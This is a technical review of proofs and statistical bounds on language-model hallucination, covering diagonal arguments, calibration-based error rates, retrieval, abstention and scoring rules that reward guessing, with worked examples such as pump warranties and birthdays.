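Continual learning produces a new state with every update, and the proof applies to all these states at once. Each state is wrong about something, but different states can be wrong about different questions. If we build Truth B from the states of a model that memorises every example perfectly, then after ten examples the model is right about $s_0$ to $s_9$ and wrong about $s_{10}$ and everything after it. The next example corrects the error on $s_{10}$. The model eventually corrects every error, but infinitely many remain at every stage. Similarly, engineers can correct any particular error about the P-40 pump, but the proof shows that no update can leave the model with no errors.

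Shi and colleagues describe continual learning as an "internalized oracle" that lets a model escape a limit on how much information it holds. Continual learning can raise that limit, but each update adds only a finite amount of information, so the updated model is still a computable function. They argue that a larger model cannot overcome diagonalisation or the halting problem because it is still an ordinary computer program. That reasoning also applies to a retrained model.

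Constrained decoding also leaves the system computable if a program applies the rule. That program takes a question and the model's token probabilities and returns an answer that obeys the rule. It and the model together form one program, so the diagonal argument applies to them. Xu and colleagues reason this way about ensembles, which combine several models. They say an ensemble is essentially a single model and cannot eliminate its own hallucinations.

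They are more hopeful about guardrails, programmed limits on what a model may do, which they consider more powerful than training examples and potentially useful against hallucination. The two remarks are consistent if whoever writes the rule already knows the answers, as with a rule that permits only the correct product code for each pump. Such a rule imposes an answer more firmly than any training example does. For the halting problem, however, a rule that permitted only correct answers would itself have to solve the problem, so no program could apply it.

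### Retrieval case by case

It is less clear whether the proof covers models with retrieval. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for single models is "inapplicable" to models that use outside knowledge, because a database or search engine gives the model information about the truth beyond its training examples. Mohsin and colleagues build on the same kind of theorem but conclude that retrieval cannot eliminate hallucination universally. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, restates the theorems as an innate limit of all computable models and calls retrieval and human intervention indispensable for that reason. This does not settle whether the limit also applies to a model with retrieval, which depends on what the external source contains and on whether its contents are fixed before or after the truth is fixed.

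Suppose first that engineers fill the store before anyone chooses the truth. Let $D$ be the store, $R(s, D)$ the passages that the search returns for question $s$, and $h$ the model that reads them. The whole system is

$$h'(s) = h\bigl(s, R(s, D)\bigr)$$

Since $D$ is finite and both the search and the model are programs, $h'$ is a computable function, and the theorem applies to it. The simplest truth for which it fails differs from $h'$ on every question, so the system is wrong about everything. Under such a truth, however, the documents are also false. If the documents list a three-year warranty and the system repeats it, the true warranty in the proof must be some other length.

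A store of true answers rules out a ground truth that differs from the system's answers on every question. Suppose the store holds correct answers to a million questions and the system always copies them accurately. The system is then guaranteed to be right on those million questions, but it could still be wrong on all of the infinitely many others.

A finite store can also cover infinitely many questions if it contains rules as well as individual answers. A page that explains addition is enough to answer every sum. For any computable truth, someone could in principle store a program that computes it, and a system that ran this program would make no errors. Xu and colleagues are therefore right if the truth is fixed before the store is chosen and the store can depend on it, but they would be wrong if they meant that a system with a given store makes no errors whatever the truth is. For the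 halting problem, no finite store is enough even when it is chosen to fit the truth, because the store and the program that reads it make up a single program, and no program solves the halting problem.

Staff can also keep the store up to date and, as with continual learning, correct each error they find. The store is still finite at any moment, so the system at that moment is a computable function and is wrong about something. Over time, however, the edits can record things that no program fixed in advance could have produced, such as the result of a coin toss or a manager's decision to extend a warranty. A theorem about one fixed program therefore does not cover the system's whole history. Such updating is the best case for Xu and colleagues' remark, but it does not guarantee true answers, because someone has to know the answer and enter it before a user asks. The manufacturer can do that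 for its warranties, but nobody has a general method for the halting problem.

The remaining possibility is a true oracle, which is never wrong about its class of questions. A system with an oracle for the halting problem could tell whether any ordinary program stops. But programs could also consult the oracle, and whether those programs stop is a new question. Turing's argument applies again: if a program with access to the oracle could answer the new question in every case, another such program could run the first on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. A stronger oracle could answer this question but would create a harder one. Imamura proves that a similar limit returns at every level of this hierarchy, even for systems that may abstain, so only an oracle for the whole truth would remove all error.

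### The "absolute escape"

Shi and colleagues claim to prove that retrieval provides an "absolute escape" from hallucination. Their theorem says that there is a truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle does not. The proof defines the correct answer to each question as whatever the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ returns:

$$f_{\mathcal{O}}(s) = \{\mathcal{O}(s)\}$$

The system sends every question to the oracle and copies the reply, so it is always right by definition.

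The same proof would work for the manufacturer's old manual. If the correct answer is defined as whatever the manual states, a system that copies "two years" never hallucinates, even though customers now have a three-year warranty. The proof guarantees that the system agrees with a source, which rules out faithfulness errors. It rules out factual errors only if the source is right about everything.

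The other half of the proof deals with ordinary models, which lack the oracle. For each model, it poses a question about the model's own output and defines the oracle's reply to be that the model's answer is wrong. This construction fails for a system that copies the oracle, because the oracle's reply would have to contradict itself. The proof therefore defines the truth so that it contradicts every model without the oracle and agrees with the one that has it.

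The step from oracles to retrieval also assumes perfect search and perfect copying, which Shi and colleagues did not achieve in their own experiment.

### Objections to the premises

The proof treats a model as a function that always gives the same answer to the same question, but real chatbots usually pick their tokens at random. Shi and colleagues adapt the diagonal argument to random output. For each model, they choose one question and define every answer to it as correct except the one that the model is most likely to give. The model's chance of error on that question is then the probability of its most likely answer, which is at least $1/N$ if there are $N$ possible answers. With a million possible answers, the proof guarantees only a one-in-a-million chance of error.

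This version also deals with the objection that many questions have more than one good answer. Suzuki and colleagues likewise replace the single correct answer with a set of acceptable ones, and they exclude questions that have none, since any system would fail on those. They add that even a question without a yes-or-no answer can have an acceptable reply. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and a reply that states this is acceptable.

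That exclusion weakens an example used by Mohsin and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, in which a user asks a model for a sentence the model cannot generate. Without a mask, softmax gives every sentence a probability above zero, so the model could generate any sentence and none meets the request. We therefore can't infer anything about the model's knowledge from its failure to find one.

A system could also refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers, but they argue that the diagonal construction applies again as soon as the model answers a question from outside its training data. A separate problem is how much a system can answer if it abstains whenever it might be wrong.

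The premise of unlimited questions seems unrealistic because every model has a limit on the length of its input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of a million tokens, there are about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of the maximum length. Because that number is finite, a table with a correct answer for every input exists mathematically, but nobody could build it, since the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A model with this limit would also fail on any question that takes more than a million tokens to state. The claim that no computable system answers every possible question correctly therefore still holds, but partly because of questions that no one will ever ask. For the questions people do ask, a model's finite capacity is a more relevant limit.

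The most serious objection is that the diagonal proof defines the truth solely to make the model's answers wrong. A pump's warranty, by contrast, is the same length whatever a chatbot answers. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a truth defined outside the set of models. Xu and colleagues apply their result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it. That argument is insufficient, because a truth can be possible in mathematics without being the truth about anything people ask.

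One reply is that someone could make such a truth real. A programmer could write a program called "contrary" that passes any question it receives to the model, waits for the answer and prints a different one. The programmer then asks the model, "What does contrary print when it receives this question?" The question has a definite answer, and the model gets it wrong. (If the model picks tokens at random, the programmer can fix the random numbers in advance.) Letting the model run the program first would not help, because the program would call the model, which would run the program again, without end. So the proof can apply to a real question, although a customer is unlikely to ask this one.

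A stronger reply uses the halting problem, whose answers are fixed rather than chosen to defeat a model. Open-ended queries include questions about whether programs stop. A system with a finite store, another update or a computable output rule is still a program, so it gets some of these questions wrong if it must always answer. This supports the claim that none of the three remedies eliminates hallucination universally better than the diagonal table does. It does not establish how often errors occur, and Suzuki and colleagues argue that their probability can still become negligible.

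Critics of the diagonal proof can also cite a positive result in the same paper. Xu and colleagues prove that some model can learn the truth completely if the truth belongs to a known list of computable functions that a program can produce. The model can simply adopt the first function on the list that agrees with all the examples so far. Suppose the truth is the eighth function. Each earlier function that differs from it gives a wrong answer to some question, and the model discards that function when the question appears among the examples. After finitely many examples, the model is right about everything, although it may not be able to tell that it has finished. The diagonal proof avoids this result by using a truth that is not on the list.

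The result helps in practice only if such a list contains the truth about our world. Suzuki and colleagues reply that nobody can assume this, because the truth may not be computable. The assumption is reasonable in a bounded domain. For example, the truth about a fixed set of product codes is a finite table, and a program can list all finite tables. The halting problem shows that the assumption fails for open-ended queries.

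Another theorem by Xu and colleagues uses a truth that looks much less contrived, the order of items in a fixed sequence, such as events arranged by date. Suppose a model has learned the order of $s_0$ and $s_1$, and a user asks whether $s_3$ came before $s_2$. If the model answers yes, the construction puts $s_2$ first, and if the model answers no, it puts $s_3$ first. Both new events come after all the earlier ones, so either order is consistent with everything the model has learned. The construction always makes the model wrong, but the order in a real archive could match the model's answer. If the two orders were equally likely and the model had no other information, it would be wrong half the time on average.

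## Limits on facts that are rare or never seen

Models get people's birthdays wrong, and the proofs about computability don't explain why, since a finite table could hold the birthday of everyone alive. A second family of arguments explains such errors using statistics and information theory. It deals with arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so nobody can work one out from the others. Hallucination here means factual error unless an argument defines it differently, and "I don't know" does not count as an error.

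### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculate a minimum rate of false statements from two quantities, one of which is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, they group statements by how likely the model is to generate them. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group have that same average probability in real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards matching the frequencies in the training text.

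The other quantity is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. It serves as an estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fact has probability $p$ of being the next one mentioned, the chance that $n$ independent mentions include it exactly once is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by $n$ gives the expected share of one-off mentions:

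$$\sum p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The chance that the next mention is of a fact missing from the text is $\sum p\,(1-p)^{n}$, where $p$ is the probability that a mention is of a given fact, $n$ is the number of mentions in the text, and the sum is over all facts. For rare facts, this is almost the same as the expected share of mentions that are of facts appearing only once in the text. So if 20% of the mentions in a text are of facts that appear only once, about 20% of further mentions from the same source will be of facts the text doesn't contain.

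A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - C - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $M$ is the share of facts that appear once, $C$ is the model's distance from perfect calibration, $F$ is the number of true statements, $H$ is the number of plausible false ones, and $n$ is the number of training documents.

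Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and when. Suppose the training text has 100 million such posts, half of them report a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for each truth. A calibrated model's minimum hallucination rate is then 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.0007, or 49.9%. The formula is not useful for birthdays unless nearly every birthday appears only once. There are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the 0.0003 term becomes 300/364, or 0.82, and the minimum otherwise falls below zero.

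The proof assumes a world that doesn't change and training documents that are all true, independent of one another and limited to one fact each. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, so relaxing them would probably add errors. The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that allows limited differences in likelihood. This assumption suits facts such as which sandwich someone ate for lunch, but it fails for sums, which follow rules, and for people who eat the same lunch every day.

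The bound also does not explain why models invent references to published papers, because most papers appear many times in a large training set. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause of those errors. Copying every document would not get around the bound either. No fact would then appear only once, but the documents would no longer be independent, and the copies would add no new information.

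### Writing compared with judging

In 2025, OpenAI published a broader result by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang. It links a model's errors in writing to a simpler task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are random picks from $E$ plausible falsehoods. The judge is the model's own probability. It accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above $1/E$. If $V$ is the number of valid statements, then

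$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times (\text{share of items misjudged}) - \frac{V}{E} - \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of the training text that it would accept. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the falsehoods. The model generates each of these with a probability above $1/E$, so together they make up more than 10% of its output.
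2. Suppose the judge also rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. Then about 10% of the model's output must consist of statements it would reject, give or take $\gamma$. At most $V/E$ of this output can be true, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/E$. The rest is false.
3. The two kinds of false output add up to about 20%. The judge misjudged 10% of the items in each half of the test, so its overall rate is 10%, half the error rate in writing.

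If a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365, the judge rejects every date, because 1/365 is below its threshold of 1/364. The judge is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so it misjudges 50% of the items. The formula then gives the model a minimum error rate of 100% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

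A further theorem applies this to arbitrary facts and allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. With $N$ training examples and at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \gamma$$

where $s$ is the share of examples that give the only answer to their question in the whole training set, and $E$ is now the number of wrong answers per question. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are one-offs, the minimum for a calibrated model is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the minimum could not be much higher.

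These rates are averages for the case where each question comes up as often as it does in the training text. Users would see fewer errors if they asked only about famous people and more if they asked about obscure ones.

The inequality between writing and judging also applies to errors not caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, gets the correct answer, 1. The question contains all the necessary information, so the remedy is a better model rather than more facts.

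### What the bounds allow

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because such a model is badly miscalibrated. If the training text answers 10% of questions with "I don't know" and the model does so for all of them, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the minimum falls below zero. OpenAI also describes a more useful system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

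A base model learns to write "I don't know" about as often as the people who wrote its training text did, though it may lack the answer far more often. Later training can change this, but it usually makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, somewhat worse. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards for good answers, and matched it less closely afterwards. Later training can also encourage guessing if developers aim for high scores on tests that give no credit for declining to answer.

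### How much a fixed program can hold

Mohsin and colleagues add a limit that applies even to a model that has seen every fact. Their Lemma 1 uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. A million yes-or-no questions have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, but there are fewer than $2^{900{,}001}$ programs of at most 900,000 bits, and each program gives only one set. Programs of that length can therefore produce fewer than one in $2^{99{,}999}$ of the possible sets.

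The lemma also claims that the model's error can exceed any chosen threshold. The counting argument proves only that the model gets at least one answer wrong. A standard result in information theory gives a better estimate. If a program has $b$ bits for $m$ random yes-or-no facts, then for almost every possible set of answers its error rate $\varepsilon$ satisfies, to a close approximation,

$$-\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon) \ge 1 - \frac{b}{m}$$

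With 900,000 bits for a million facts, the error rate is at least 1.3%, and with 500,000 bits it is at least 11%. A larger shortage of bits forces more errors, and a program with enough bits need not make any.

The lemma is about most mathematically possible truths, and the real world has far more pattern than those. For example, one short program can answer every sum. Birthdays do have to be stored one by one, but each takes only $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. The birthdays of eight billion people would take 68 billion bits, or 34 billion parameters at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, so it would have enough room. The main obstacle to knowing everyone's birthday is that most of these dates appear in no training text.

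### How many examples a model needs

Theorem 4 of Mohsin and colleagues concerns $m$ unrelated yes-or-no facts. According to the theorem, a learner that is to keep its error at or below $\varepsilon$ on all of them, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, needs a number of training examples of at least the order of

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{m}{\delta}$$

A lookup table is a counterexample if every training example is correct and is equally likely to be about any of the facts. After $n$ examples, the chance that a particular fact has not yet come up is $(1-1/m)^n$, which is less than $e^{-n/m}$. The chance that any of the $m$ facts is missing is therefore at most $m e^{-n/m}$. This falls to $\delta$ when

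$$n = m \ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

For a million facts and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 16.8 million examples. The table then makes no errors, so it meets the target for every $\varepsilon$. But the number in Theorem 4 grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ignoring the constant factor, which the theorem does not specify, it is 168 billion for an error of 1% and 16.8 trillion for 0.1%. Whatever the constant, a small enough $\varepsilon$ pushes it above 16.8 million, so the theorem cannot hold in this setting.

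The proof mistakenly treats a number of examples known to be sufficient as necessary. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ applies to settings with very noisy examples, where the right answer appears only slightly more often than the wrong one.

Mohsin and colleagues are right that the number of examples needed rises in proportion to the number of facts. A table that guesses whenever a fact is missing gets half of those guesses wrong, so it needs about $m \ln(1/2\varepsilon)$ examples to learn $m$ facts with an average error of $\varepsilon$. For a million facts and an error of 1%, that is 3.9 million examples. This proportional growth does not support their claim that eliminating errors about arbitrary facts would take exponential amounts of data.

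Real training is harder than this because text mentions some facts far more often than others. If a fact appears once in a billion examples, a learner needs about three billion examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A language model also learns less from each example than a table does. The 16.8 million examples contain each fact about 17 times, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 statements of each fact to reach two bits per parameter.

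### Probability beyond the observed text

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, perhaps a model could stop by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate $I$ as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training text. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most $K$ true statements and $U$ unseen ones, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

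$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge I\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta U}\right)$$

Suppose there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, and the model gives 10% of its probability to the unseen ones (its innovation rate). With 99% probability, its hallucination rate is at least 9.999%. This holds whether the model spreads the 10% over many unseen statements or puts it all on one, because almost all unseen statements are false. The size of the training text does not appear in the formula, so more text helps only if it lowers the innovation rate.

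Under these assumptions, a model is certain to avoid hallucination only if it never produces a statement missing from its training text. But a model can infer some new statements from what it has read. Suppose it has read that the P-40 pump's warranty lasts three years from delivery and that a plant received its pump in March 2023. It can conclude that the warranty ends in March 2026, even if no document gives that date. The theorem assumes that this date is no more likely to be right than any other. It also treats everything in the training text as true, including an old manual.

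Das and Srivastava tested the link on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, as judged by people and four language models. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so they counted garbled sentences as hallucinations but not sensible sentences that were false. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about factual error.

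### Confident errors when memory is short

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every fact and may reject any statement it does not recognise. They prove that if the model's memory is limited, even the best use of it produces confident falsehoods.

They treat the model as a membership tester, which reads a statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the statement belongs to the set of known facts. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores for facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution for all other statements. When facts are a tiny share of plausible statements, the memory needed per fact is

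$$\text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) \text{ bits}$$

where KL measures how much the two distributions differ, and designers may choose whichever distributions meet their error limits at the lowest cost. For a tester that accepts every fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of the falsehoods, the cost is $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits.

For example, the tester could store a short fingerprint of each fact, which is a code computed from its text. Ten bits allow 1,024 different fingerprints, so a false statement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the one it is compared with. If it matches, the tester cannot distinguish it from a fact and gives it the same confidence. Each extra bit per fact halves the chance of a match.

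Suppose a user asks such a system for the birthday of someone it has no record of, and the system tests all 365 dates. If the matches are independent, it has a 30% chance of accepting at least one date with full confidence. In the other 70% of cases, it can answer "I don't know".

If the system also rejects 10% of the facts, still using ten bits per fact, the share of accepted falsehoods falls only from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 3,200. Guo and Li prove that if a tester has limited memory and uses the logarithmic loss common in training, the best strategy is to recall all the facts and give each falsehood either no confidence or the same confidence as a fact. A stricter threshold for accepting statements reduces false answers but makes the system refuse to confirm some true statements.

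The problem disappears with enough memory. Recording exactly which million of a trillion plausible statements are facts takes about 21 bits per fact. But the memory required grows with the number of plausible statements, and open-ended queries have no limit on that number.

Guo and Li report the predicted errors in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on invented identifiers and real book numbers. However, the theorem is about judging statements rather than writing them, and it matters only if room for arbitrary facts is scarce. Guo and Li argue that it is, because language and reasoning compete with these facts for capacity and training discourages pure memorisation. But when Kaplan and colleagues taught a small model a million places with random identifiers, it lost little of its earlier knowledge, so a shortage of room does not explain every error.

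### An unpredictable world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) argues without a formula that hallucination is inevitable. (He was not involved in the diagonal proof by Xu and colleagues.) He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. False memorisation contradicts something in the training text, and further training can correct it. False generalisation is a wrong answer about a case outside the training text. He assumes an open world, in which a system faces unlimited time, space and tasks, so the future may not resemble the past. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which has always been fed in the morning and so expects food on the day it is slaughtered.

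Past experience therefore cannot guarantee a correct answer. But an answer without a guarantee can still be right, and the turkey's prediction was right on every day but one. To show that errors must happen, Xu would also need to show that every pattern a model relies on eventually fails. The argument gives no error rate either.

Xu considers two ways to avoid hallucination. The first is to answer "I don't know" whenever the training text lacks the answer. Xu objects that a useful system should be able to work out 1 × 2 after reading that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. But that answer follows from the two statements, so a system could give it and still abstain when an answer does not follow from its training text. The second is to use another model to detect false answers. Xu replies that the detector would also have to generalise to new cases. This is a good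 objection to a trained detector, but not to software that checks product codes against a complete list.

### Competing components inside a model

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) uses "hallucination" to mean confidence beyond what a model's components supply. He treats the model as an auction in which components with partial knowledge, such as groups of neurons, compete to influence the answer. An ideal auction would report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence of its own, give every relevant component a reason to take part, and produce the best answer their knowledge allows. No auction can do all four when the components share a fact and compete to assert it. The proof assumes that each component has its own private knowledge and uses an earlier economics theorem about auctions.

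In a second version, the components forecast the next token, and the imbalance appears when they give different probabilities to the token that actually comes next. Suppose two components give that token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their losses, −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.2, average 0.92, but their average forecast of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. The difference of 0.22 is a simple example of confidence added by combining forecasts. If both components had given 0.5, there would be no difference.

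The difference is 0.22 whether the token makes the sentence true or false. In a third version, based on the design of current language models, the gap even depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, although the output stays the same. Karpowicz acknowledges that his theorems do not prove any answer false, so they do not support the claim that models must make factual errors.

### Which limits the remedies move

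For each argument, the table shows whether each remedy changes the number of unseen facts, the room to store facts, or neither. It lists the two parts of continual learning, new training text and added weights, separately because they have different effects.

| Argument | Retrieval | New training text | Added weights | Output rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated models (Kalai and Vempala; OpenAI) | Fewer unseen facts | Fewer unseen facts | Neither | Neither |
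| Program length (Mohsin and colleagues) | More room | Neither | More room | Neither |
| Number of examples (Mohsin and colleagues) | Fewer unseen facts | Fewer unseen facts | Neither | Neither |
| Innovation (Das and Srivastava) | Fewer unseen facts | Fewer unseen facts | Neither | Neither |
| Membership testing (Guo and Li) | More room | Neither | More room | Neither |
| Open world (Xu) | Fewer unseen facts | Fewer unseen facts | Neither | Neither |
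| Competing components (Karpowicz) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Das and Srivastava treat a model and its search as one system that has observed both the training text and the external store. This system can still produce statements found in neither, which they give as one reason retrieval does not eliminate hallucination. According to Guo and Li, memory is no longer the limiting factor when a model has an external store. Neither account covers failed searches or misread passages. According to Karpowicz, retrieval does not remove the conflict between components, but it supplies evidence for checking an answer. Under certain conditions a program can determine whether the evidence supports the answer, although a supported answer can still be false.

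Training on new text can even make a model accept a larger share of falsehoods if the model stays the same size. Suppose a model has ten billion bits to store a billion arbitrary facts, or ten bits per fact. Adding another billion facts leaves only five bits for each, and the share of falsehoods the model accepts rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32.

An output rule adds room for facts only if it comes with stored answers, such as a list of product codes. It can still restrict what the model does with facts it has not seen. A rule that permits only exact sentences from the training text or the store reduces the innovation rate to zero. A rule that requires a date instead forces the model to guess unseen birthdays, because it blocks "I don't know".

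Suppose again that 20% of birthday questions are about people missing from the training text, and that a store holds three quarters of those birthdays. With perfect search and reading, the unseen share falls to 5%, and the minimum error rate of a calibrated system falls with it. Extra weights cannot reduce the 5%, because the system has no text to learn those birthdays from. A rule that blocks any date without a supporting passage would make the system abstain on these questions. It can answer them correctly only after someone records the birthdays.

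## Whether low error rates or abstention answer the argument

A system that must be wrong about infinitely many questions might still be reliable. Its errors could be so rare that hardly any user encounters one, or it could say "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer. In this section, hallucination means a false answer, unless an argument also counts abstention as hallucination.

### How infinitely many errors can be rare

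Suppose that a question has $n$ characters with probability $1/2^n$, so that half of all questions have one character, a quarter have two, and so on. A system answers every question of up to 20 characters correctly and every longer one wrongly. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is only

$$\frac{1}{2^{21}} + \frac{1}{2^{22}} + \frac{1}{2^{23}} + \dots = \frac{1}{2^{20}}$$

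or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues use this kind of example to explain how their result is consistent with the diagonal proof. They prove that a certain training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero whatever the true answers are, even if no program can compute them. They compare this with data compression, where engineers can shorten long messages by giving up on a large set of very unlikely ones. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

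The theorem has four conditions:

1. The training questions are independent draws from the same mix of questions that users ask.
2. Every training answer is acceptable.
3. There are enough examples.
4. Engineers know something about the lengths of users' questions, such as that at least 99% have no more than 200 characters. They need a guarantee of this kind for every share below 100%.

The last condition lets engineers calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without it, the error still falls eventually, but nobody can say how many examples that will take. For any number of examples, there is some truth and some mix of questions for which the method is wrong at least half the time on average.

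### How much data the theorem demands

The training method in the proof is called Rote Memorizer. It stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. Let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of characters in the alphabet and $q$ the share of questions longer than $n$ characters. To keep both the error rate and the chance of failure below $2q$, it is enough to have

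$$\frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{q} \ln \frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{2q}$$

examples. With 26 letters and a space, $n = 20$ and $q = 1/2^{20}$, that is about $10^{38}$ examples for an error rate of two in a million. If everyone alive wrote one example per second, this would take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ years. An error rate below 1% takes about $7 \times 10^{16}$ examples, and the system then learns only questions of up to eight characters. "How long is the warranty" has 24.

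A better method could manage with fewer examples, but if the answers follow no pattern, it would still need an impractical number, because it could answer unseen questions only by luck. Suppose all questions of the same length are equally common. To be wrong only twice in a million questions, any method would need to have seen about half of all 18-character questions, which takes at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ examples.

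Suzuki and colleagues stress that real language models do not need this much data. They assumed nothing about language or the truth because the diagonal proof makes no such assumptions. Real models can also use patterns, which help with sums but not with birthdays or product codes. The theorem therefore shows that infinitely many errors do not imply frequent errors, but it does not show that the errors of any existing system are rare.

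### When a low average is not enough

An error rate applies to a particular mix of questions, and the mix can change. Suppose the pump manufacturer's website starts adding a 25-character order reference to every question. Every question is then longer than 20 characters, so the example system's error rate rises from one in a million to 100%.

If no question becomes more than $k$ times as common as before, the error rate can rise at most $k$-fold. A thousandfold change could turn one error in a million into one in a thousand. This limit does not apply to questions that nobody asked before, such as those about a new pump. OpenAI lists such changes in the questions people ask among the causes of hallucination. It gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that is rare in training text and may mislead some models.

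Someone who wants false answers, such as an attacker who plans to register package names that a model invents, will look for prompts that produce them. An error rate averaged over ordinary users' prompts does not measure how hard those prompts are to find.

The harm from an error matters as well as its probability. A service that answers a billion questions a day with an error rate of one in a million gives 1,000 false answers a day. That may be acceptable for film trivia but not for drug doses. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing an invented acronym with a false capacity limit for an elevator. Suzuki and colleagues grant that whether a small error probability is acceptable can depend on the domain.

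Such a low error rate is also hard to confirm. If a system makes no errors in $N$ independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/N$. To confirm a rate below one in a million, they need about three million tests without an error.

### Abstention and the reward for guessing

Suzuki and colleagues count Rote Memorizer's blanks as hallucinations unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If blanks count as abstentions instead, the system never gives a false answer, however little data it has, and more data only increases its coverage.

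OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline those questions. It attributes much of the remaining guessing to how developers test models. Let $p$ be the chance that a model's best guess is correct. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is therefore the better strategy even for a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is 1/365. Of the ten popular benchmarks OpenAI examined, nine score this way. Only WildBench, which grades answers on a scale, can give some credit for "I don't know".

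A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and an abstention earns zero. Answering pays if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t > 0$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being correct is above $t$. A penalty of one point sets this threshold at 50%, three points at 75%, and nine points at 90%. With a three-point penalty, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

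*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer scores $1-t$ and a wrong one scores $-t$. It notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model accurately estimates its own chance of being correct. An overconfident model will still guess too often.

Users may reward guessing too. Imamura cites a 2024 study by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an admission of ignorance.

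### What a system that never errs must leave unanswered

A system that always abstains is never wrong, so Imamura asks how much a system can answer if it must never give a false answer. Each system is a program that always finishes and replies "yes", "no" or "abstain".

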